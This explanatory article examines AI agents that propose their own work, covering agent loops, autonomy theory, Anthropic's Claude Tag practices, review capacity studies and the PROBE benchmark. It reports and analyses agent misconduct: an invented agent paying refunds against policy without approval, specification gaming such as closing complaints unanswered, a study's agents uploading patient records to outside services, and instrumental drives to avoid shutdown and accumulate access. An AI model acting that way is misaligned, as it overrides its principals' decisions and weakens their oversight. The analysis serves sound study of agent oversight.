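# AI agents that propose their own work: objectives, shared context, roles and limits

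## From assigned tasks to a standing objective

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools over many steps instead of only answering questions. The tools might be a web browser, a company database, an email account, or a command line for running programs. People usually give an agent one task at a time, each with a stated end, such as fixing a specific bug or summarising twelve contracts.

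Some agents now receive an objective instead of assigned tasks. An objective specifies a result to work toward, such as fewer customer complaints, but not the tasks needed to achieve it. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a broad written objective for a team of people and agents a "north star".) The agent looks at the current situation and proposes tasks or projects that nobody asked it for. In some arrangements, it starts on them without waiting for approval. When an agent chooses its own next task, with or without approval, this is called self-direction.

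An agent that proposes its own work can fail in a new way, by choosing the wrong task. A person who assigns a task knows roughly what a good result looks like and can usually spot a bad one. When an agent chooses the task, it may carry it out flawlessly and still produce work that is worthless or that conflicts with something a colleague has already started. It therefore matters whether the proposals are good, what an agent must know about its team and its role to make good ones, and how far it may go before a person has to decide. It also matters who measured the results, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents.

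### How an agent runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop, gives it tools and stores its notes. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the model reasons and plans, a memory holds context, and external tools such as search engines and databases let the system act.

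On each turn of the loop, the harness reads the current state, which includes the person's instruction, notes from earlier turns and the last tool's result, and passes it to the model. The model outputs the next action. The harness carries it out, for example by running a database query, records the result and starts again. The model keeps no record between calls, so anything the harness doesn't store is missing at the next turn. These gaps cause more serious problems when an agent runs for days rather than minutes.

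The loop is older than language models. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, wrote it out in Z, a notation for specifying programs. Slightly simplified, their agent picks its next actions by a function of three things:

*next actions = f(goals, what the agent perceives, environment)*

After an agent acts, its environment has changed and its history includes the new actions, and it applies the same function again to choose what to do next. In a basic agent, the goals stay the same from turn to turn. An agent with an assigned task works this way, choosing actions toward a fixed goal and stopping when it reaches it. An agent with a standing objective also has to produce new goals as it goes, and the loop has no built-in stopping point, so somebody has to add a limit on steps, money or time.

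### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two open-source projects made this kind of loop famous in the spring of 2023. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes how both began. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT on March 30. Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, set out to build a company run entirely by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but decided that his prototype would work better as an agent that manages tasks. A friend named it BabyAGI.

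Auto-GPT's main idea, as Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, describe it, was to split a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones again, until each was small enough to execute directly. BabyAGI kept a running to-do list, and its loop is simple enough to give whole:

1. Take the first task off the list and ask the model to carry it out, with the objective and related earlier results as context.
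2. Store the result.
3. Give the model the objective, the finished task, its result and the current list, and ask for new tasks.
4. Ask the model to reorder the list in light of the objective, and go back to the top.

BabyAGI directs its own work only in step 3. The prompt in the *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a popular toolkit for chaining model calls, describes the model as a "task creation AI" and asks for tasks that serve the objective. The inputs don't include who else is working or what a team has already decided. The list can also grow with every finished task, so it may never run out. In the version documented in LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the loop ends when the list is empty or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations, and it probably often stops at the maximum.

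The results were limited. Kahn reported that Nakajima's original did not act on its own answers, and LangChain's demonstration without tools produced a list of tasks but no concrete results. According to Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could*, the general-purpose agents of the time could do little beyond making lists. These findings come from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of what the same loop does with a current one. They do show that generating plausible tasks was not the hard part, even then. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that his first worry was that a loop that keeps calling a paid model can run up a large bill by accident.

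### Four decisions that "autonomy" runs together

People describe as autonomous both an agent that works all night on one named bug and an agent that decides for itself which bugs deserve attention. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) lists several kinds of autonomy, including goal autonomy, norm autonomy, autonomy in delegation, discretion and control autonomy. For agents at work, the main distinctions are who sets the objective, who proposes the tasks, who approves them and who carries them out.

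A person or an agent can hold each of these, and handing over one doesn't mean handing over the others. An agent that works all night on a named bug holds only the last. A planner (an agent that creates tasks) may leave all the execution to people or to workers (agents that only carry out tasks).

An invented example shows how much depends on the middle two. A company that sells kitchen appliances online has a backlog of 400 customer complaints, and its support manager brings in an AI agent.

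Suppose she gives it the fixed task of sorting the complaints by cause and counting each group. The agent reads them, returns a table and stops. The table shows that 130 customers complained about a tracking page that marks parcels as delivered two days before they arrive, and she decides what to do about it.

Now suppose she gives the agent an objective, to reduce complaints about deliveries, and asks to approve each proposal before work begins. The agent finds the same 130 complaints and proposes correcting the tracking page, writing to the affected customers, and refunding their postage. She approves the letter. She rejects the refund because the finance team settled the refund policy last month, and puts the tracking page correction on hold because a colleague in logistics is already rewriting the page. The agent has no access to either fact. Its proposals are sensible given what it knows,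 and she loses a few minutes reviewing them.

With the same objective and no approval step, the agent corrects the page, writes the letter and pays the refunds by lunchtime. The customers are happy, but the company has broken its own refund policy 130 times and now has two versions of the tracking page. The model made no error, and a more capable model with the same information might well have done the same thing faster.

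| Decision | Fixed task | Objective with approval | Objective without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Who proposes tasks | Manager | Agent | Agent |
| Who approves them | Manager | Manager | Nobody; the agent starts |
| Who carries them out | Agent | Agent | Agent |

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) gives an explanation that still holds up for why people accept the risk in the last column. It distinguishes closed delegation, in which the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only executes it, from open delegation, in which the client specifies an abstract action, or just a result, and the contractor works out how to achieve it. Clients delegate openly partly to save effort. The deeper reason is that they often cannot fully specify the work,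 because doing it well takes local and current knowledge that only the contractor will have. The support manager, for example, did not know about the tracking page until something had read all 400 complaints.

The same ignorance makes open delegation risky. A contractor who sees more than the client may do more than was requested, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call overhelp, or may replace the client's plan with a better one. In the extreme case, the contractor may pursue interests the client never mentioned and leave the requested work undone. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disputes collaborative conflicts because they arise from a willingness to help. The refunds in the invented example are one such conflict. An agent's overreach is therefore not always a sign of bad intent or a broken model.

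Their paper also treats checking the result as a separate task to assign. The client can check the work, leave the check to the contractor, give it to a third party, or skip it. Approval comes before the work and a check comes after it, and an organisation can have either without the other. In the no-approval version above, a check the next morning would have caught the refunds, but only after the money had gone out.

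### Choosing means and choosing goals

The agent does not set the objective in any of the three arrangements. Agent theorists have long argued about whether an agent could set its own objective and what that would mean.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. His later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), describe executive autonomy as independence in how an agent achieves a given goal. The complete form, which he calls goal autonomy, is having goals of its own. He also insists that autonomy is relational, meaning that an agent is autonomous from someone, for a particular goal, and in a particular context.

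Luck and d'Inverno made a similar distinction but, unlike Castelfranchi, held that autonomy is absolute: it "either exists or it does not." In their framework an agent is any object that serves a goal, even if the goal is entirely someone else's, so a cup holding coffee qualifies without having a goal of its own. An *autonomous* agent must generate its own goals from motivations, which are standing preferences that do not describe any particular state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. They also describe a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tyres to cars, but when its power runs low it replaces them with the goal of recharging, and when it risks overheating it generates the goal of pausing.

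The two accounts differ on an agent with a standing objective. The complaints agent has only executive autonomy by Castelfranchi's test, because the manager supplied the goal and the agent worked out tasks that serve it. The case is less clear by Luck and d'Inverno's test. "Bring down the number of complaints" describes a state of the world, so it looks like an ordinary goal adopted from someone else. "Treat customers well" describes no particular state. It works more like a motivation, and an agent that keeps deriving new goals from it closely resembles the tyre robot, whose designers also supplied its motivations. The vaguer the objective a person writes, the more of the goal-setting the agent does.

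*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that invent their own goals and learn to reach them by trial and error ("autotelic" comes from the Greek words for self and end). It defines a goal as a pair, *g = (z, R)*, where *z* is a compact description of the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress toward it. In the standard set-up, engineers supply both parts for every goal, but an autotelic agent has to produce descriptions of new goals and work out for itself whether it is getting closer to them.

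A manager who writes "treat customers well" has described the goal (*z*) but not how to measure success (*R*). If the agent then decides to measure success by the number of open complaints, it has filled in half of the goal itself. An organisation can therefore believe that people set the objective while an agent decides what counts as reaching it.

### Two worries about open objectives

Specification gaming is a failure in which a system satisfies the wording of its objective but not the intent. An agent that must reduce the number of open complaints can do so by answering them, by closing them unanswered, or by moving the complaint form to a page that nobody finds.

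The argument assumes that an objective's wording differs from its intent in some cases, that the agent's search will reach one of those cases, and that whatever scores the result checks only the wording. The first assumption is hardly in doubt. Wooldridge and colleagues, some of whom work for Fetch.ai, which builds a platform for agents, say that the software agents of the 1990s never caught on partly because preferences were hard to convey. A human assistant who books a trip from London to Delhi knows without being told that saving £10 does not justify a nine-hour stopover in Moscow. No one could write down all such knowledge in advance. Wooldridge and colleagues think that language models go a long way toward solving this problem because they pick up nuance from ordinary language.

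That is a fair objection to the older worry that a machine will take its instruction literally because it has nothing else to go on. But a model may represent what people meant and still ignore it when it acts. Chen and colleagues tested 21 language-model agents in scenarios with no malicious instructions or broken tools. In one sample scenario, an agent summarises patient records in an overwhelmed hospital while staff press for the next batch, and the risky response is to upload the records to an outside service because that would be faster. They found that this broad type of behaviour, which they call intrinsic value misalignment, was common across models. The rates deserve caution because language models generated the scenarios, another model judged the answers (with human verification), and the framing of a scenario strongly changed how often agents misbehaved. The study is decent evidence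 that the failure occurs without provocation, but it doesn't reliably show how often it would occur in a real hospital.

A bounded task reduces this problem. An agent told to "sort these 400 complaints by cause" has fewer ways to follow the instruction while missing its purpose, and the manager can check the table against a handful of complaints. The agent could still miss the purpose, for example by putting 300 complaints under "other".

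The second worry, instrumental convergence, concerns what an agent would do in pursuit of its objective. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Money, computing power and access help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on, because an agent can't advance its goal once it is shut down. Ordinary means-end planning is therefore enough to lead an agent to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, whether its goal is curing a disease or clearing a backlog.

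This argument needs stronger assumptions. The agent must plan well enough to find these steps and must understand that it can be shut down. More resources and more time must keep advancing its goal. Nothing else in its design may weigh against taking these steps, because Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, but it does not give the probability that any particular agent will act this way. How closely today's language-model agents resemble the single-minded planner that both men had in mind is an empirical question that the theory cannot settle.

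In the complaints example, the agent could resolve more complaints if it were allowed to edit the website, had a larger budget for model calls, or were no longer shut down each night. A conscientious employee might ask for the first two. Part of the difficulty is that a request for access looks the same whether the agent needs it for the work or is gathering whatever might be useful later.

With a fixed task, these incentives end when the task is finished. Once the agent has sorted the last of the 400 complaints, it gains nothing from more access and loses nothing if it is shut down. Until then, the incentives still exist on a smaller scale. A shutdown at complaint 200 would leave the task unfinished, and an agent built to make as sure as possible that its table is correct could always use one more check and the computing power to run it. A deadline and a budget reduce these incentives, provided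 the agent can't change either. With a standing objective, new complaints arrive every morning, and there is always something that more time and access would help with.

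## Anthropic's human-agent teams and the written north star

Anthropic gives standing objectives to some of the agents that work inside the company. *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), by Kristen Swanson of Anthropic's education team, explains how. The post appeared on June 24, a day after Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which puts a shared Claude agent into the workplace chat program Slack, and it also serves as marketing for that product. It is still useful because it specifies what a team should have in place before asking an agent for ideas.

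Its four lessons are to let agents read widely, give every person and agent a role, set a north star, and extend trust gradually. Agents often start proposing projects at the third step, when a team that already has context and roles adds a goal. The complaints agent in the invented example shows why the order matters. It had a goal but couldn't see what its colleagues had decided, so a more ambitious goal would only have produced more proposals that clashed with their work.

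### Decisions that agents can read

An agent on one of these teams can use only the text it can search, which at Anthropic means Slack messages, code, documents and meeting notes. It can't see a decision that two people reached in a corridor or a private message. Anthropic's teams therefore make new channels public within the company by default, record every decision in a channel, document or set of notes, and write those notes so that agents can find them.

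Some information still has to stay restricted. Anthropic draws a handful of security boundaries, each around whole Slack workspaces, document libraries and collections of meeting transcripts, and every teammate inside a boundary, human or agent, gets the context inside it. It avoids separate sharing rules for each file and channel because people would have to keep working out which agents may see which threads, and Anthropic reports that humans and agents alike find this difficult.

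According to Anthropic, agents that can read the decisions from team meetings won't suggest projects that the team has deprioritised, and agents that can read other teams' product specifications can recommend approaches that worked for those teams. The first claim is slightly too strong. An agent with access to the notes still has to search for the right one before it proposes anything, and it has to recognise that a decision from March overrides a plan from January. Somebody also has to have recorded the decision, preferably with the reason, since a project dropped for lack of staff may deserve another look once the staff arrive. Anthropic doesn't report how often its agents proposed rejected work before and after they could read the notes.

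### A roster of people and agents

The second step is a roster that lists the humans and agents on a team and what each one owns. One agent might own a project's data analysis while another enforces the design standard and a third summarises research. People settle these roles in conversation with the agents when a project starts. Each agent gets the tools its role requires, such as access to a data warehouse for the analyst or a browser-testing tool for the quality checker. An engineering team at Anthropic writes its agents' roles into "skill files", reusable instructions that others at the company can use to set up the same type of agent. When the team's software releases became more complicated, it added a release manager agent.

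A roster mainly prevents duplicate work. Anthropic warns that without clear roles, people end up running many personal agents on the side. Duplication is common with metrics. Five people might ask five agents for the same figure, when one shared agent could calculate it once and show everyone the same number.

An agent that proposes work can also use the roster to see where to send a proposal. If the complaints agent had known that logistics owned the tracking page, it could have sent its 130 complaints to the colleague who was rewriting the page. It would still have needed to see her current tickets to know that she had started, because a roster lists responsibilities but not current work. Anthropic recommends rosters from experience and reports no comparison between teams with and without them.

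### A goal, and the agents allowed to propose

At Anthropic, humans always set the team's north star, after context and roles are in place. They debate it, ground it in the company's mission and business goals, and share it with the agents in writing. They then name the agents that may propose new workstreams, because Anthropic doubts that every agent on a team will have the skills and trust this requires.

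Naming an agent in this way leaves open who approves its proposals, and Anthropic's account is fairly vague on that point. An Anthropic course on human-agent teams addresses the question more directly, with an exercise in which readers identify who on their team would approve or reject an agent's unrequested proposal. If nobody has that job, proposals will probably either pile up or go ahead by default.

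Anthropic gives one example of this step. An internal tools team had the north star "make product onboarding more helpful", and an agent proposed new wording for the onboarding error messages. Anthropic says the changes "measurably increased onboarding success the following week".

This evidence is weak because Anthropic doesn't give the size of the increase or the number of people who went through onboarding, and doesn't mention a comparison group that kept the old messages. Onboarding success could have risen because the following week's users were more experienced, or because the team changed something else at the same time. The phrase "more helpful" also doesn't specify a measure, and it's unclear who chose onboarding success as the right one.

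The larger gap is that Anthropic picked this example without reporting how many proposals the agent made that month or what share of them people accepted. If people had to reject hundreds of bad ideas to find this one, the agent may have taken up more of the team's time than it saved. A fair test would list every proposal over some period, record which ones people accepted and what those achieved, and compare them with proposals from the team's human members.

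The example makes it believable that an agent with a broad goal can find a small improvement that people had overlooked. But error messages are a favourable case. Language models handle text well, and a team can rewrite a message in minutes, see the effect within days and restore the old version if the new one does worse. A proposal to drop a product or hire a contractor has none of these advantages.

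### Earning autonomy by type of task

Anthropic's teams start by reviewing an agent's work by hand. They give feedback, turn what they learn into checklists, and track which kinds of task the agent handles reliably. When the agent succeeds repeatedly at one kind of task, they widen its scope for that kind. Anthropic reports that engineers have successfully dispatched agents to handle 500 bug fixes independently, but not how many of those fixes needed correcting later.

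Granting autonomy by type of task is sensible because success at one type doesn't always predict success at another. An agent that has fixed 200 broken links has shown almost nothing about whether it should issue refunds. An agent's record can also go out of date when its model changes. Anthropic advises teams to test tasks again at that point, since prompts may need rewording and a guardrail that helped an older model may hold back a newer one. Retesting also matters because the new model hasn't yet earned the trust that people gave its predecessor.

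The most detailed case concerns an engineering leader who took over a team with a large backlog. He asked a few people and a few agents to help him work through it:

1. One set of agents read every item in the backlog, checked whether anyone was working on it, and gave each unowned item a complexity score.
2. Another set took the items of low and medium complexity and wrote code changes for them.
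3. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked the ones that needed human input.
4. People then taught the agents to bring that kind of decision to them directly, so that hard trade-offs still reached a person.
5. Each week the agents compiled a report that included "lessons & missteps", to avoid repeating their mistakes.

Over time, the leader gave the agents more complex changes and spent less time guiding them. The agents had modest self-direction. They chose among known problems in a backlog that people had already written, and did not have to find new ones.

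Steps 3 and 4 would be the easiest for other teams to copy, because they turn real decisions into a rule for escalation. But once people stop reviewing everything, they see only what the agents escalate, so they miss any hard decision that an agent mistakes for an easy one. The weekly report doesn't solve this, since an agent can only list the missteps it has noticed. People would have a better chance of finding these mistakes if they regularly checked a random sample of the decisions that agents had *not* escalated.

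Anthropic also recommends checking before a person sees the work at all. In what it calls the doer-verifier harness, one agent does the task and another checks it, using tests for code or rubrics and style guides for documents. A second look can find a good deal. In a case that Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, describes, an employee asked Claude to collect every product problem that enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. The write-up listed 37 issues. When she asked Claude to check its work, it found 15 more, so the first version had missed at least 29% of the total. (The same agent did the checking, so this was not a full doer-verifier pair.)

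A verifier agent is of more limited use for proposals. It can confirm that a new error message follows the style guide, but it needs the team's priorities to judge whether the message was worth working on. It may also make the same mistakes as the first agent if both run on the same model.

Molly Villagra, a product counsel on Anthropic's legal team, set up a Slack channel in which Claude reviews marketing material before a lawyer sees it. Every Friday, Claude reviews the week's feedback from lawyers and proposes a change to its shared instructions, and Villagra approves or rejects the change. Todorova reports that the channel cut review time from a day or longer to 30 minutes per item, but cautions that such times reflect individual employees' experiences with specific tasks. The weekly schedule limits how many proposals Villagra has to read, and she knows the subject better than Claude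 does.

### Claude Tag

Claude Tag turns much of this into settings. A member of a Slack channel types @Claude with a request, and the agent breaks the task into stages, works through them and posts the result in a thread that others can read and continue. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that an internal version creates 65% of its product team's code. In *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, Nolan (2026) instead attributes to Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code, the claim that the tool approves and incorporates 65% of the code changes the team submits. Neither figure shows how much of the work the agent proposed. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was courting business customers ahead of a likely stock market listing.

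In a channel, Claude acts through its own accounts, not those of the person who asked. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that administrators set Claude's access for the whole workspace and can change it for individual channels. Public channels share one identity, while each private channel has its own. Memory is divided the same way, so what Claude learns in a private legal channel stays out of the wider workspace. Administrators can read, edit and delete these memories.

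The feature closest to self-direction is Claude's "ambient" behaviour, as Anthropic calls it. At launch, Claude could flag relevant information and follow up on threads that had gone quiet, if a customer enabled this. It judged each message separately until August, when Anthropic gave it the context of the whole channel, according to the company's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026). It can now answer briefly, start longer work in a new thread, add a message to work already under way, or stay silent.

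In Anthropic's illustration, one engineer has a theory about a bug, another has the evidence for it, and neither has time to investigate. Claude connects their messages and opens a thread with the investigation already running. Nobody requested or approved the work, although Claude stays within the access administrators have configured. This is a mild form of self-direction, because people can ignore an investigation they don't want. Automatic responses would carry more risk in a channel where Claude could also change customer records. According to Anthropic's documentation, they are on by default, and any channel member can switch them off.

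Anthropic claims that the August change made Claude "roughly 30% better" at judging when to respond. It grades these choices against a rubric that covers how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person could answer better. But it doesn't publish the scores or explain what improved by 30%, so outsiders can't interpret the number.

People can also give Claude standing jobs, called routines, such as writing a daily summary or monitoring another channel. Anthropic's *Set up routines* notes that anyone in the channel can list, edit or disable them. A routine keeps running after its creator leaves the organisation unless someone removes that person from the channel.

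Spending limits stop an agent's loop that would otherwise have no stopping point. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* describes a hard cap for the organisation, further caps for individual channels, and alerts to administrators at 75% and 95% of any limit. Claude declines work that would exceed a cap rather than stopping halfway through it. A cap limits the cost of bad proposals but doesn't identify which proposals are bad.

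In its June launch post, Anthropic told administrators that they could view a log of everything Claude had done and who had requested each task. However, its later help page, *Review what Claude Tag has done*, states that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". An administrator has to piece events together from Slack threads, a list of scheduled jobs, and the logs of each connected tool. This is harder for unprompted work, because there is no requester to ask why it was done.

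### Broad context and confidentiality

An agent needs to read widely to propose good work, but everyone who can talk to it gains some of its access. Anthropic acknowledges that a person without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access.

Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* objects that "a Slack invite is now an access grant." In its example, a marketer joins a channel for a product launch and asks Claude how many enterprise accounts signed up last week. Claude gives her the number from a data warehouse she was never given permission to use, and she could ask for source code in the same way. After the launch the channel goes quiet, but she stays in it and keeps her access. Oasis Security has a commercial interest in raising such concerns, but the example follows directly from the design Anthropic describes.

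Anthropic relies on companies to draw a few clear boundaries around workspaces and private channels, so that people know what they are sharing and with whom. Administrators can limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see, restrict who may use Claude, and keep sensitive connections in small private channels. By default, Claude doesn't work in channels that include guests from outside the company. Anthropic also plans to have Claude act only when both the channel and the individual user have permission.

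This answer protects confidentiality, but it gives the agent less context. Anthropic also says that the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start. The two pieces of advice conflict in any channel with mixed membership, because one junior member reduces what the agent may read for everybody. And if the legal team has dropped a feature in a private channel, an agent in the engineering channel can still propose it, so the promise that agents won't revive rejected projects holds only within an access boundary. Tighter boundaries will produce more uninformed proposals, and a company with many secrets should expect to reject more of them.

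Employees may object to an agent that follows workplace conversations and decides by itself when to step in. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* predicts that staff and compliance teams will scrutinise such an agent. If people respond by moving candid discussions into private messages, the agent loses the kind of context that the first lesson is meant to provide.

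### How many proposals people can review

Once the backlog agents had become more independent, their leader coached them to treat human attention as scarce. They learned to batch their questions, repeat the context a person would need, and limit how many things each person saw at once. Some people at Anthropic have an agent that only decides which messages to pass on to humans. Others limit how much work agents do in a day to keep the review queue manageable. Anthropic doesn't report how long the queue became.

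*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements of pull requests at another company. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for others to review before it is merged into a shared codebase. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company, a mid-sized software firm, set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company shared its records but took no part in the analysis.

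The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For the main estimates, He and colleagues kept the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This design, a staggered difference-in-differences, controls for stable differences between developers and for trends that affect everyone. It can't fully replace random assignment, since developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

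| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but AI may not have caused all of that increase. In their preferred estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI use. Two alternative methods give smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant. The raw increase matters more for review capacity, because reviewers have to deal with every pull request, whatever caused it. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

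The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month as the volume of work rose sharply, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals were surely fine, since an experienced engineer can recognise a good small change at a glance. But visibly attentive review per person hardly changed, which suggests that it is close to a fixed quantity.

The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. He and his colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, because these measures miss many defects and anything that makes code harder to maintain. A high merge rate is weak evidence of good code once reviewers have become more lenient.

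Open-source projects show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review at 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, but the rate for contributors who operate fleets of agents fell below 30%. Those contributors were already getting less review than others in early 2024, at about 50%, before the study detected any AI-written pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly finds that most open-source pull requests by a person working with an AI closed without an explicit review.

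None of these studies separates work an agent proposed from work a person requested. A proposal is in some ways easier to review than code, since it may be one paragraph long. But the reviewer has to judge whether the work is worth doing, which depends on priorities, budgets and other people's plans. Someone also has to check the finished work from each approved proposal. If the support manager in the complaints example needed four minutes per proposal and the agent sent 60 a day, she would spend half her working day on approvals before looking at any results.

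She would probably start to approve proposals without reading them properly, and the approval step would no longer filter out much. Acceptance rates would also be hard to interpret, because an agent whose proposals are approved 95% of the time may have excellent judgement or a manager who doesn't read them closely. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how thorough reviews are as well as how many changes they cover, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The simplest equivalent for proposals is to limit how many an agent may have open at once, so that it has to rank its ideas before a person does.

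## Tests of whether unrequested proposals are useful

A cap on open proposals makes an agent rank its ideas, but even the top-ranked ideas may not be worth a person's time. To judge whether they are, a team needs to know whether the agent found a real need, whether people accepted the proposal, whether the finished work helped, and how much of a burden the bad proposals were. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A manager may approve a proposal because it sounds sensible and then see no fall in complaints, or reject a good one because she is rushing to a meeting. Anthropic's onboarding example covered the finished work but not the burden of bad proposals.

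### Precision, recall and false alarms

Precision is the share of an agent's proposals that are worth making. Recall is the share of worthwhile problems that the agent finds. An agent can usually raise its recall by proposing more, but its precision tends to fall because it has to include ideas it is less sure of.

Suppose the kitchen appliance company from the earlier example has 20 problems worth fixing this month, and the support manager tries two agents. Each useful proposal saves her staff 30 minutes, after subtracting the time needed to carry it out. She takes four minutes to read each proposal, useful or not.

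| | Cautious agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 15 | 120 |
| Useful proposals | 12 | 18 |
| Precision | 80% | 15% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Time saved | 360 minutes | 540 minutes |
| Time spent reading | 60 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Net gain | 300 minutes | 60 minutes |

The eager agent finds six more problems and is worth a fifth as much. A proposal is worth sending if

*p × V > C*

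where *p* is the probability that it is useful, *V* is the time a useful one saves, and *C* is the time needed to read it. Here *p* has to be above 4/30, or about 13%. The eager agent's overall precision of 15% clears that bar, so it looks acceptable on average. But compared with the cautious agent, it sends 105 more proposals to find six more problems, a success rate of under 6%. The manager would do better to keep the agent and make it stop much earlier.

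The ranking depends on what the problems are worth. If each useful proposal saved five hours, the eager agent would rank higher, by 4,920 minutes to 3,540. A team looking for security holes should therefore accept many more false alarms than a team tidying its documentation. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, but it includes neither *V* nor *C*, so a team can't choose an agent from it alone.

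The calculation also slightly overrates the agent that makes more proposals, because it assumes the manager reads the 120th proposal as carefully as the first.

### PROBE: finding a problem nobody mentioned

*Proactive Agent* (Yaxi Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, an early test of unrequested help with a collection of annotated suggestions for coding, writing and everyday tasks. Tests of this type mostly covered what a user was doing at that moment, so they didn't measure whether an agent would notice a deadline the user had missed two weeks earlier.

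Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactivity*, built a test with a longer view. They work at Fastino.ai, an AI company, and call the test PROBE, for Proactive Resolution of Bottlenecks. Each of its 1,000 cases describes a working person, including their colleagues, priorities and frustrations, and supplies a pile of their emails, calendar entries and documents. Somewhere in the pile is a bottleneck, an important problem that the person could act on. The agent has to do three things:

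1. Search: list the documents that contain evidence of the bottleneck.
2. Identify: describe the bottleneck, including who is holding things up and why.
3. Resolve: choose one action from a list of about 25 and fill in its details, such as the recipient and the deadline.

In one case, an outside firm has sent a corporate finance manager, the user, data for a report that a committee will review on Monday. The file is in the wrong format, and his request to the IT department to convert it has gone unanswered for three days. The agent must infer this from several documents. Its available actions include escalating a support ticket, presumably the right choice, and plausible distractions such as sending a status update.

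The people and problems are synthetic. Pasternak and colleagues started from 235 real LinkedIn profiles and used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to generate the rest. The average case has 79 documents and about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a novel. To stop agents from solving cases through quirks in the generated text, the team had GPT-5 look for such shortcuts in samples of five cases, and revised the process until GPT-5 found none that worked.

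Search is scored on precision and recall, calculated over documents rather than proposals. For identification, an answer earns 1 point if every detail is right, 0.5 if the essential details are right but some others are wrong, and 0 otherwise. For resolution, the right action earns 1 point with all its critical details and 0.5 with most of them.

| Model | Search precision | Search recall | Identification | Resolution |
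|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

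Pasternak and colleagues describe the top result as 40% success. That figure includes half points, so the best models completely resolved at most 40% of cases and may have resolved considerably fewer.

GPT-4.1-mini identified the bottleneck as well as much stronger models did, but it rarely pointed to the right documents and did half as well at resolving the problem. If an agent says that a report will be late but attaches the wrong emails, the reviewer has to redo the search before approving anything. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, scored almost nothing for identification because it described bottlenecks too generally.

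#### Where the agents failed

The failure analysis covers five of the models. When they misidentified a bottleneck, they got the root cause wrong in 65% to 85% of cases and named the wrong person in 47% to 78%, depending on the model. They also often got the deadline wrong or left it out. They named the wrong people even though each case included a description of the user's colleagues and their responsibilities, much like the rosters Anthropic recommends. A roster evidently doesn't help much if the agent can't connect the names on it to what is happening in the emails.

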